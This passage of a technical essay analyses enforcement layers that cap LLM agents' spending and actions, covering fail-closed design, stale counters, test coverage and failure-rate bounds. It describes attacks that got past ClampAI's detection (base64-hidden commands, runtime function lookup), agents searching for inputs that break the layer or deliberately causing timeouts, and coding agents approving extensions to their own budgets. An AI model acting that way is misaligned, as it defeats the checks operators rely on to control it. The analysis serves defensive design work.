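The workers also need their shares before the outage. If they have already spent $6 from the common budget and then each assume a share of $1.25, the total can reach $14. The shared counter should deduct each share when it assigns it. Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)* applies this approach to requests and has separate settings for a proxy with no assignment and one whose assignment has expired. Its example fails open, allowing all requests when there is no assignment. Expiry creates a risk that two workers will spend the same share, so the original holder must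 stop spending an expired share before the counter gives it to another worker, even if the holder is cut off from the counter.

Workers can also check a local copy of the shared total that is slightly out of date. Let M be the highest total cost of calls that can be missing from a worker's copy when it makes a check. For the last call to start, with cost c:

```
true total before the call  ≤  copy + M
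copy + c                    ≤  B             (the check passed)
true total after the call   ≤  B + M
```

Suppose each worker makes one call at a time, no call costs more than $3, and each worker's copy is missing only the calls that other workers have in flight. Then M = 7 × $3 = $21, and the total can reach $31. This is the same bound as for eight threads that all check before any of them charges.

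A delay adds calls that have finished but haven't yet reached the copy. If the copy is δ seconds old and every call lasts at least ℓ seconds, each of the other workers can have δ/ℓ such calls, rounded up, plus one in flight:

```
M = 7 × (δ/ℓ rounded up + 1) × $3
```

With a ten-second delay and calls that last at least five seconds, M is $63 and the total can reach $73. Longer delays can't raise the total above $80 if each worker counts its own calls immediately.

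An operator who knows M can keep spending within the cap by stopping the workers when the copy reaches B − M. With a $1,000 budget and M = $63, the workers would stop at $937. With a $10 budget this is impossible, because M is larger than the budget.

### TokenOps and slow counters

TokenOps, the cost-control wrapper from Microsoft mentioned under code-path arguments, fails closed in its strict version. The bound B + M applies to the default version because that version's local copy of the total lags behind the true total.

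An early version of the system had a more basic fault. A research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes, each with its own counter and the full $2 budget, so together they could spend $4 while every local check passed. The system also passed all its tests. Microsoft fixed the fault by moving the counter into a shared ledger.

Even with a shared ledger, two calls can both pass the check before either is charged. The TokenOps ledger also tracks calls in flight, which helps only if checking a call and registering it happen as one step. In the code that Microsoft shows, they are separate steps, so two processes could still pass the check together unless a lock elsewhere covers both steps.

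A slow counter can be worse than one that is down. *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures* (Jaffer, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief technology officer, describes a hundred copies of the gateway each waiting 30 seconds for Redis, then all querying the main database at once and overloading it. LiteLLM now uses a circuit breaker, which makes the gateway skip Redis and use the database after five failures in a row, then try Redis again after 60 seconds.

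Jaffer writes that limits stay enforced throughout. By the argument over modes, this is true only if the database contains all the spending Redis had recorded by the switch. But LiteLLM also advises operators to write spending to the database only every 60 seconds, so the database could be a minute behind. In that case the bound is B + M, where M covers a minute of calls from every copy of the gateway. When the gateway switches back, Redis also needs the spending from the outage.

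Jaffer describes a single test request after the 60 seconds, but his code lets every request through to Redis until the test succeeds or fails. This could bring back some of the waiting that the circuit breaker should prevent, though it doesn't by itself endanger the budget.

### Acting without the model

ClampAI scores each available action on factors such as expected progress, cost and risk, and normally lets the model choose. If the model call times out, or the reply is unreadable or names an action that doesn't exist, the program takes the highest-scored action within budget. The stated aim is that a model failure never stalls execution.

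The cap still holds under this fallback, because the kernel checks the substitute action like any other, and a proof that covers arbitrary actions also covers those chosen by a scoring formula.

The action may still be unwanted. Suppose an agent has drafted a reply to a customer and the model would next have asked a colleague to review it. The model call fails, and `send_email` has the highest score because it finishes the task, so the customer receives an unreviewed email. If the provider is down for an hour, the program could keep choosing actions without the model until the budget runs out. The operator may have permitted emails only because the model usually judges well when to send one. Stopping, or restricting the fallback to actions that only read data, would respect the same cap with less risk.

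### Emergency actions and a cap that is never exceeded

Taken literally, ClampAI's budget cap (T1) conflicts with its claim about emergency actions (T8), which exist to keep the system from getting permanently stuck. If the counter has reached a $10 cap and an emergency action costs $1, T8 requires the action to run, which brings the total to $11 and makes T1 false. Three readings avoid the contradiction.

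- Emergency actions are free. Both claims hold, but the bound on the number of steps, which needs a minimum cost above zero, no longer covers emergency actions.
- Emergency actions cost money that T1 doesn't count. The cap then applies only to ordinary spending, and the bill can exceed it.
- The operator keeps a reserve. If ordinary actions may use only $8 and an emergency action costs $1, two emergency actions always fit. T1 holds for the full $10, but T8 fails at the third emergency action.

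ClampAI labels T8 "conditional", and zero cost is the most natural condition. That reading would also fit a statement from when the project was called ConstrAI, that neither user input nor the model's output can override the budget. On the other two readings, the statement holds for total spending only if the emergency reserve is limited or the model can't trigger these actions.

An agent that can propose an emergency action can propose it in any state and any number of times, so the action should be harmless when repeated. Closing a session is a good choice, but sending the operator an urgent message needs its own limit.

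### Degrading before halting

VERONICA-Core has four responses to a call: allow, degrade, rate-limit and halt. Degrading lets the call go ahead in a reduced form, for example with a limit of 2,048 output tokens, while halting blocks it. Rate-limiting slows the agent down, which gives people time to notice a problem but doesn't reduce the total it may eventually spend.

TokenOps follows a similar sequence. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the run to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from the information it already has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps limits that call's output or halts the run. It always halts the run at the cap.

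A spending cap can still hold after the switch to a cheaper model if the layer has the new model's price and its token estimates remain high enough.

The switch also lets an agent with $2 left make forty more calls at $0.05 each instead of four at $0.50. If each reply can trigger a tool with no declared cost, the agent can cause ten times as many effects for the same money. An operator who relied on the budget to limit the number of actions needs a separate limit.

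Nothing guarantees that the cheaper model behaves like the original. For instance, evidence that the original ignores malicious instructions in web pages doesn't show that the cheaper model will. If another company provides the cheaper model, switching to it also sends that company the conversation, which a confidentiality policy may forbid.

In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, TokenOps reduced the average cost from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The test didn't compare TokenOps with a simpler cap, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the graded responses. Microsoft also notes that a cost cap can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and leaves measuring the accuracy of halts to later work.

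Halting a run preserves the cap if the calls still in progress have reservations. Resuming the run preserves the cap only if it keeps its old counter. In TokenOps, a halted run stays halted until an operator resumes it. VERONICA-Core's integration with the agent framework AG2 has a mode that blocks all agents at once and then recovers in two steps.

### When stopping does harm

The argument for failing closed is short:

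1. The guarantee covers every run, including runs in which the check fails.
2. When the check fails, the layer can't tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.
3. If it lets actions through anyway, it will let a forbidden one through in some run.
4. Refusing an action never breaks a policy that only limits what the agent does.
5. So the guarantee survives a failed check only if the layer refuses.

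The conclusion is only about compliance with the policy, though, and stopping can cause harm that the policy doesn't cover. Suppose an airline agent cancels a customer's flight, and the shared counter fails before the agent books the replacement. The layer refuses the booking, and the customer has no flight even though nobody has broken a rule. Microsoft's TokenOps similarly makes halting a last resort because halting a legitimate run causes the outage that the operator wanted to avoid.

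An operator may reasonably choose to fail open if an extra $3 matters less than interrupted work, but the operator then has no guarantee during outages. Denying only some requests doesn't restore it. Envoy, for example, can deny half of all requests during a failure, but any request it allows may break the limit.

A better answer is to stop only in states where stopping does no harm. Call these safe stopping states, and let f(s) be the cost of the cheapest way to reach one from state s. With u already spent, the layer allows an action of cost c that leads to state s′ only if:

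```
u + c + f(s′) ≤ B
```

Suppose cancelling and booking cost $1 each and the counter is at $9. A plain cap allows the cancellation, which brings the total to $10, and then refuses the booking. The new rule refuses the cancellation because the two steps together would bring the total to $11, so the customer keeps the original flight.

The rule preserves the invariant u + f(s) ≤ B, so the agent can always afford to reach a safe stopping state. The operator must know f(s) to apply it, which is hard if prices change or seats sell out. The worker must also hold the money for the remaining steps locally, or an unreachable counter will block those steps. Even then, the layer can't make the agent take them.

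Some systems therefore make finishing part of the fallback. In the default mode of Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, an agent with 20% or less of its budget left gets one final turn to save its work and write a summary. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and one turn may not be enough to finish a half-completed booking. *From Refusal to Recovery* trains a guardrail to replace risky actions with safe ones instead of just blocking them. The paper reports good results in simulated driving and e-commerce, but these experimental results don't guarantee safety.

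A layer that fails closed will also refuse compensating actions, such as restoring the cancelled booking, unless the operator exempts them. Exempt actions raise the same questions about cost and repetition as ClampAI's emergency actions.

tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (2026) proposes restricting irreversible actions earlier than others. With 80% of the budget used, the cap would block an external email whatever its token cost, but it would still allow a sandboxed search at 99%. This makes it less likely that the budget runs out just after an irreversible step. It can also block the step that would have completed the task, so the operator still needs to know which states are safe to stop in.

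Asking the agent whether to continue is a poor fallback. Ramp Labs let coding agents decide whether to extend their own token budgets. The agents approved the extension 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally. If a layer lets the agent decide whether to continue after a check fails, it would probably behave much like one that fails open.

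## Tests and coverage as evidence for the assumptions

A theorem about an enforcement layer can't provide evidence for its own assumptions, so developers mostly rely on tests. Many publish a count of passing tests or a coverage percentage next to their theorems, but both figures are easy to misread.

### What a passing test shows

A test of the ten-dollar layer might request four summaries and check that the layer runs three and refuses the fourth. If the test passes, the budget held for one sequence of proposals, with one price table, on one machine and one version of Python. The claim covers every sequence, so the developer still needs a reason, such as the induction in the code-path argument, to think the untested sequences behave like the tested one. A failing test is more conclusive, because one sequence that spends $13 refutes the claim.

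Unlike a proof, a test runs the real interpreter, lock and operating system, so it can expose a fault anywhere in the trusted base. For example, running Dyad's quota functions revealed the refunds that Agenra's model had left out.

A passing test is evidence only if the test ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that passed on checks it never ran, much as Cryspen's build settings accepted proofs without checking them. It lists nine cases in which someone presented a weaker result as a stronger claim. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the mistake. *Silent Success* also notes that existing test methods don't establish whether the tested cases belong to the domain the claim is about. For example, a suite that uses only whole-dollar prices may pass in full without showing what the layer does with other prices.

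### Full coverage and two faults it misses

Coverage is the share of the code that a test suite executes. Developers measure it in several ways:

- Line coverage is the share of executable lines that at least one test runs.
- Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during the tests. An `if` has two outcomes, true and false.
- Condition coverage looks inside each decision. Line 6 of the ten-dollar layer joins two conditions with "or", and full condition coverage requires each of them to be true in some test and false in another.

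Two short tests reach 100% on all three measures for the part of the layer that handles proposals. One requests `delete_files`, and the other requests four summaries in a row.

| Proposal | `tool not in permitted` | `spent + cost[tool] > B` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_files` | True | Python skips it | Refused |
| Summaries 1 to 3 | False | False | Run |
| Summary 4 | False | True | Refused |

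Both tests also pass on a layer that accepts a price of NaN, because the test prices are ordinary numbers. They pass on the version that checks and charges under separate locks, again with full coverage, because they send one proposal at a time. A coverage tool records which lines ran, but not which values those lines handled or the order in which two threads reached them.

Coverage also can't reveal missing code. The layer needs a check that every price is finite, but nobody has written one, so the tool has no unexecuted line to report.

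### How well coverage predicts fault detection

A test suite can't find a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a bad sign. Whether high coverage is a good sign is an empirical question, which Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied in five large Java programs in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They built 31,000 suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each by sampling at random from the tests the programs' developers had written.

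They measured the quality of a suite using mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, such as a different constant or a missing function call. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails when run on that mutant. Suites that kill more mutants presumably find more real faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage predicted a test suite's effectiveness less well when they compared suites of the same size. Larger suites had higher coverage and also killed more mutants. The researchers measured how closely two rankings of the suites agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With size held constant, the agreement between coverage and effectiveness fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for the date library Joda Time. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the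 suite size and type of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but is a poor target. They noted that the US aviation standard for the most critical flight software requires a strict form of condition coverage, which may add expense without improving quality.

The study treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants. Its authors acknowledged this as a weakness.

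Holmes later co-wrote a paper criticising the method. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that size and coverage rise together almost by definition, so holding one fixed weakens the apparent effect of the other. It also shows that random suites of a fixed size can hide a real relationship. For one fault in a JavaScript compiler, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect it, and a random tenth of the tests has a 0.91 probability of including at least one of the 23. Nearly every suite then finds the fault, whatever its coverage, and even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.56. This second criticism applies mainly to studies of whether a suite finds one particular fault, and less to the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

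Chen and colleagues then chose tests the way a developer might, adding a test only if it covered something new. Across 231 real faults, suites chosen by coverage detected more faults than random suites of the same size. Once the tests covered everything they could, further tests chosen by the mutants they killed detected still more. Coverage is therefore a sensible guide to which test to write next, even though the final percentage is weak evidence about the faults that remain. Fault detection may also not rise linearly with coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises earlier work by Chekam and others in which fault detection improved markedly only at high coverage.

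Many developers now let language models write their tests, usually by giving the model the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the older studies with over 100,000 tests from 11 models. Some coverage measures helped to rank the models when the code they were given was correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, but coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug.

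An enforcement layer is usually in the second situation, since its developer wants to know whether the present code is right. Suppose a model receives the layer with the minus sign in line 6 and writes a test based on what the code does. The test may assert that the layer allows five summaries. It would pass and cover the faulty line, then fail if someone later corrected the fault.

### Zero failures in n trials

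Tests support a numerical claim only under further assumptions. Suppose each trial is an independent random draw from the situations the layer will meet, and let p be the probability that the policy fails in one trial. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound at 95% confidence, one rules out every p for which that chance is below 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05,   so   p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
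```

For large n the bound is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 6,100 | 0.05% |

"95% confidence" means that a layer that fails in more than 6.4% of situations would pass 45 random trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular layer has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 6.4%, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the trials.

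Even a clean test record gives only a weak bound on the failure rate. After 160 clean trials, the number in Khan's live test of Token Budgets, a failure rate of 1.9% is still possible. At that rate, an operator who starts 500 runs a day could have about nine violations daily.

Repeating a trial doesn't help if nothing about it varies. The ten-dollar layer is ordinary code, so the same four requests for summaries will give the same result a thousand times in a row. Repeated trials are informative only to the extent that the proposals, prices or thread timing differ.

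### The published figures

ClampAI reports that its kernel passes 45 of 45 attack scenarios. If the 45 had been drawn at random from all the attacks the software will face, this result would put the failure rate below 6.4% with 95% confidence, but no list of all attacks exists to draw from. Developers write scenarios for the attacks they think of, and they have usually thought of a defence against those attacks too. The developer may also have run the scenarios, fixed whatever failed and repeated this until all 45 passed, which would produce the same score however many other attacks would succeed.

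In a separate evaluation with 39 attack vectors, ClampAI detected 35, which the project reports as 89.7% recall. To its credit, the project published the four misses, which include commands hidden in base64, a common text encoding, and a Python feature that looks up a function by a name assembled at run time. If the 39 were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about 22%. But attackers don't choose at random, and anyone who reads the project's list of limitations can choose a kind of attack that works.

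According to the project, these four attacks evade detection before the kernel receives a description of the action, and the kernel itself has no known bypass. If so, the theorems about the kernel would still hold, but one of their assumptions fails. Either the hidden command runs without passing through the kernel, which violates complete mediation, or it reaches the kernel under a harmless description, which makes the declaration false.

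The project also has a test file that runs 1,000 random tasks, which fits the formula better. If all 1,000 pass, the bound is 0.30%, but it applies only to tasks like those the generator produces.

VERONICA-Core reports over 6,100 tests. Most tests in a library check small functions one at a time, and very few try to break the spending limit, so these can't be treated as 6,100 random trials that bound the failure rate at 0.05%. A large number of tests is also weak evidence in general. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that nearly all the suites it studied had close to 100% line coverage, and that coverage barely predicted how many mutants they killed (a correlation of 0.11). Suites with more tests killed somewhat fewer mutants (−0.31). Adding a test to a suite can't make it detect less, so the negative correlation reflects other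 differences between suites, but it does make the number of tests a poor way to compare two projects.

The project's automated checks also require at least 90% test coverage. In a library of 10,000 lines, that would leave up to 1,000 lines untested, and the ten-dollar layer is only eight lines long. A reader would need to know whether the tests cover the code that reserves budget, and can't learn that from the overall percentage.

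VERONICA-Core also lists 20 attack scenarios, including data theft and the search for credentials. It accurately calls them a regression suite, because rerunning them on every release shows that the defences against these 20 attacks still work. For a spending limit, a more interesting check is the job that runs the tests on a version of Python without the global lock that normally stops two threads from executing Python code simultaneously. Races are more likely there, so the tests have a better chance of exposing them.

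### An agent that searches for the failing case

Even a perfect random sample of test inputs gives no protection against an agent that looks for failures. Suppose the layer mishandles one tool argument in a million. It would pass a test of 6,100 random arguments more than 99% of the time, but an agent that has worked out which argument causes the fault can send it on every attempt.

The bound limits how often failures occur when someone other than the agent chooses the input. When the agent chooses it, safety depends on whether a failing input exists and whether the agent can find it. The agent can learn from each refusal, but even one that only guesses will eventually find a failing input if one exists. At 10,000 guesses a day, it would find a one-in-a-million fault in about 100 days on average.

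So a tester should search too. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) treats stress testing as a search for counterexamples with a limited budget, rather than a fixed list of scenarios. The tester makes small changes to an agent's inputs and injects faults into its tools and memory, looking for a combination that breaks a stated rule. A successful search produces a record that developers can replay and identifies the first step that broke the rule. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how well this works. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out violations, because the deployed agent may be a stronger searcher than the tester or have more time.

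### Very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't establish the usual target for life-critical software, which was at most one failure in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on 10,000. Building several versions of the software and assuming they fail independently doesn't help, because establishing that independence would take just as much testing.

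Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They argued that, with no other evidence, software that has run for t hours without a failure has roughly an even chance of running for another t hours without one. A year without failure is therefore far too little evidence to expect a thousand more.

The limit is less severe for the enforcement layer's own code than it was for aircraft, because a check is quick. At ClampAI's claimed rate of 45,600 checks per second, testing three billion random proposals would take less than a day. But a trial that includes a call to a real model might take two seconds, and three billion such trials would take 190 years. Testing can therefore establish very low failure rates for the comparison in line 6 under random inputs, but not for assumptions about providers and tools.

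### Property-based tests and mutation tests

In an ordinary test, the developer writes down an input and the expected result. In a property-based test, the developer writes a property that should always hold, and a program generates the inputs. For the ten-dollar layer, the test could be:

```
repeat many times:
    choose a random budget, price table and sequence of proposals
    run the layer on the sequence
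    check: declared cost of the calls that ran ≤ budget
```

This tests the policy itself, and it can find failures the developer never imagined. The results depend on the generator. One that produces only whole numbers will never try NaN, and one that sends proposals one at a time will never expose a race. To find races, the developer also has to generate random orders of events for two or more threads.

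Mutants, which researchers use to compare suites, can also show a developer what a particular suite fails to check. Here are three mutants of the ten-dollar layer and what the two tests from the coverage example make of them:

| Change | Do the two tests notice? |
|---|---|
| `+` becomes `-` in line 6 | Yes, because the fourth summary runs |
| `>` becomes `>=` in line 6 | No, because neither test brings the total to exactly $10 |
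| Delete the lock in line 5 | No, because only one proposal arrives at a time |

The two surviving mutants show that the test suite still needs a test that spends exactly $10 and one that sends proposals in parallel, even though all three coverage measures were already at 100%. OpenClaw applies the same idea to models by keeping deliberately broken versions that must fail their checks.

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original code. If amounts are whole cents, for example, no test can detect a change from `> B` to `>= B + 1`. No program can recognise all such equivalent mutants, so people have to inspect the survivors. A more serious limit is that mutation tools make small changes to existing code, so they won't reveal that the finite-price check is missing.

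### Testing production code against a proved model

A proof about a model assumes Deployed ⊆ Model. Differential testing checks this assumption on random inputs by sending each one to both the model and the production code and reporting any difference in their outputs.

Amazon uses this method for Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. When an application checks whether a user may perform an action, Cedar allows it if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean, with 5,700 lines of proofs, alongside about 15,700 lines of production code in Rust. The proofs show, for example, that Cedar denies any request that satisfies a "forbid" rule. Amazon could have run the Lean model itself in production, but the team wanted ordinary Rust code that is easier to debug and maintain.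 As a result, the evidence that the Rust code matches the model comes from tests.

Amazon's servers test each property for six hours every day, with millions of inputs for most properties. Fully random inputs would be nearly useless because most rules would refer to users or files that don't exist. So the generator first creates a description of the data, then data that fits it, and then rules and requests that refer to that data.

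Writing the model and the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and random testing exposed another 21. Of the 21, differential tests found 10 and property-based tests found 11, mostly in the parser and other parts without a Lean model. A typical property was that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

A disagreement between the Lean model and the Rust code doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case, the Lean model rejected a valid form of internet address that the Rust code correctly accepted. In another, the two measured text length in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users too. Differential testing can't detect a mistake that the model and the code share.

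Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed, which is rarer and more useful than a list of successes:

| Reason for the miss | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The tests didn't call that part of the interface | 3 |
| The generator produced only well-formed rules and data descriptions | 3 |
| The input that triggers the bug is too hard to generate | 2 |
| The generator happened not to produce the right input | 1 |

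One of the two hard cases was a check that never finished on certain inputs. The team found it while trying to prove in Lean that the check always finishes, and thought testing was unlikely to have found it. The proofs and the tests revealed different faults, which is a good reason to use both.

Cedar also shows why coverage is weak evidence. One test generator reached every line of the code under test, yet 35.5% of the conditions from a related generator were just "true" or "false", which exercise very little. A new generator reduced this share to 9.7%.

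The bug counts come from Cedar's own developers and can't show how many bugs remain. But they do show that experienced programmers who had a proved model available still wrote production code that differed from it in at least ten ways. The developer of a smaller layer should expect similar differences, and the testing method takes little work to copy. The transition system for the ten-dollar layer fits in a few lines of Python, and a test could give both it and the real layer the same random sequences of proposals and compare every decision. None of this would test whether the agent can act without going through the layer, and an application can also ask Cedar for a decision and then ignore it.

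### Adding up the risks

The evidence for different assumptions comes in different forms, and an operator needs a way to combine it. A violation requires at least one of the theorem's assumptions A₁ to Aₙ to be false, so:

```
P(violation) ≤ P(A₁ false) + P(A₂ false) + … + P(Aₙ false)
```

The assumptions don't have to fail independently. If two of them fail together, the sum counts that outcome twice, which only makes the bound larger than it needs to be. Here is an example for the ten-dollar layer, with invented probabilities that each assumption fails at some point during a month:

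| Assumption | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The code matches the model | 0.1% |
| Every effect passes through the layer | 1.0% |
| Tools do only what they declare | 2.0% |
| Declared costs are at least the real ones | 3.0% |
| The check and the record survive crashes and outages | 0.5% |
| Sum | 6.6% |

Suppose the operator can make only one improvement. A complete proof of the code would reduce the bound from 6.6% to 6.5%. Comparing the price table with the provider's published prices every morning might reduce the cost term from 3.0% to 0.5%, and the bound to 4.1%. With these figures, the daily check reduces the bound 25 times as much as the proof does. Other figures would give a different result, but a developer who publishes a proof about the code and nothing about prices has probably worked on one of the smaller terms.

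Over a year, the same rule gives a bound of 12 × 6.6%, or 79%. This bound is valid but may be far too high, because some failures persist and the sum counts them again each month. For example, a plug-in that bypasses the layer in January probably does so in February too.

The uncertainty of the estimates also adds up. If each of the five figures were an upper bound at 95% confidence, the confidence that all five are right could be as low as 75%. The sum also covers only the listed items. A paper proof may contain an error, like the false step about NaN, so the sum should include a separate term for that.

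### Probabilistic contracts and the adversary

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing agents around such probabilities. It divides enforcement into three layers. One checks a plan against the user's intentions and the rules, another checks whether the system is certified for its current surroundings, and a third controls physical execution. Each layer has a contract under which its guarantee holds with a certain probability if its assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. The paper's example is a robot in a care home that must visit three rooms without disturbing residents who are resting.

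If the three layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the paper's simplest lower bound on the probability that the system is safe is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, which is one minus the sum of the failure probabilities. With 98%, 99% and 97%, the failure probabilities add up to 6%, so the system is safe with a probability of at least 94%. An exact formula multiplies the probability that the first layer succeeds by the probability that the second succeeds given the first, and then by the probability that the third succeeds given the first two, but someone has to estimate each conditional probability.

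Another formula is wrong as printed. It is meant to improve the simple lower bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose all three layers fail only together, 10% of the time. The simple bound is 70%. Adding 10% for each of the three pairs gives 100%, although the system is safe only 90% of the time. Adding two thirds of the pairwise total instead gives a valid bound, which here is exactly 90%. The error matters because layers built on the same language model may fail together, as Bensalem and colleagues themselves warn.

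The paper acknowledges that the probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the steps aren't independent trials. The uncertainty grows as more layers contribute estimates. A new version of the model or a change in the surroundings requires new measurements. The paper leaves these problems open.

A failure rate measured under ordinary use is weak evidence of how a layer will perform against an attacker, for the same reason that the zero-failure bound breaks down. Bensalem and colleagues mention adversarial prompts as a source of joint failures and conclude that the bounds would then be valid but too cautious. That is true only if the individual probabilities are still right, and an attack can change those too. If a layer blocks 98% of unsafe plans in testing but an attacker finds a wording that always gets through, its block rate against that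 attacker is 0%.

Despite the objection, an operator can use records to estimate some of the probabilities in the sum, such as those of crashes, lost replies and price changes, because these events mostly happen regardless of what the agent wants. The estimates still need care because an agent can deliberately cause some timeouts. The agent's proposals need no probability because the theorem covers every sequence of them.

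The difficult terms are those for weaknesses an agent could look for, such as a path around the layer or a flaw in the parser. Such a weakness either exists or doesn't, so a figure like 1% can only express how strongly the operator believes that it exists and that the agent could find it. Proofs, audits and determined searches can justify a lower figure, but a count of passing tests can't by itself. If an operator can't defend any figure for such a term, the remaining option is to change the system so that the agent has less to attack, for instance by removing the shell tool or the process's network access.
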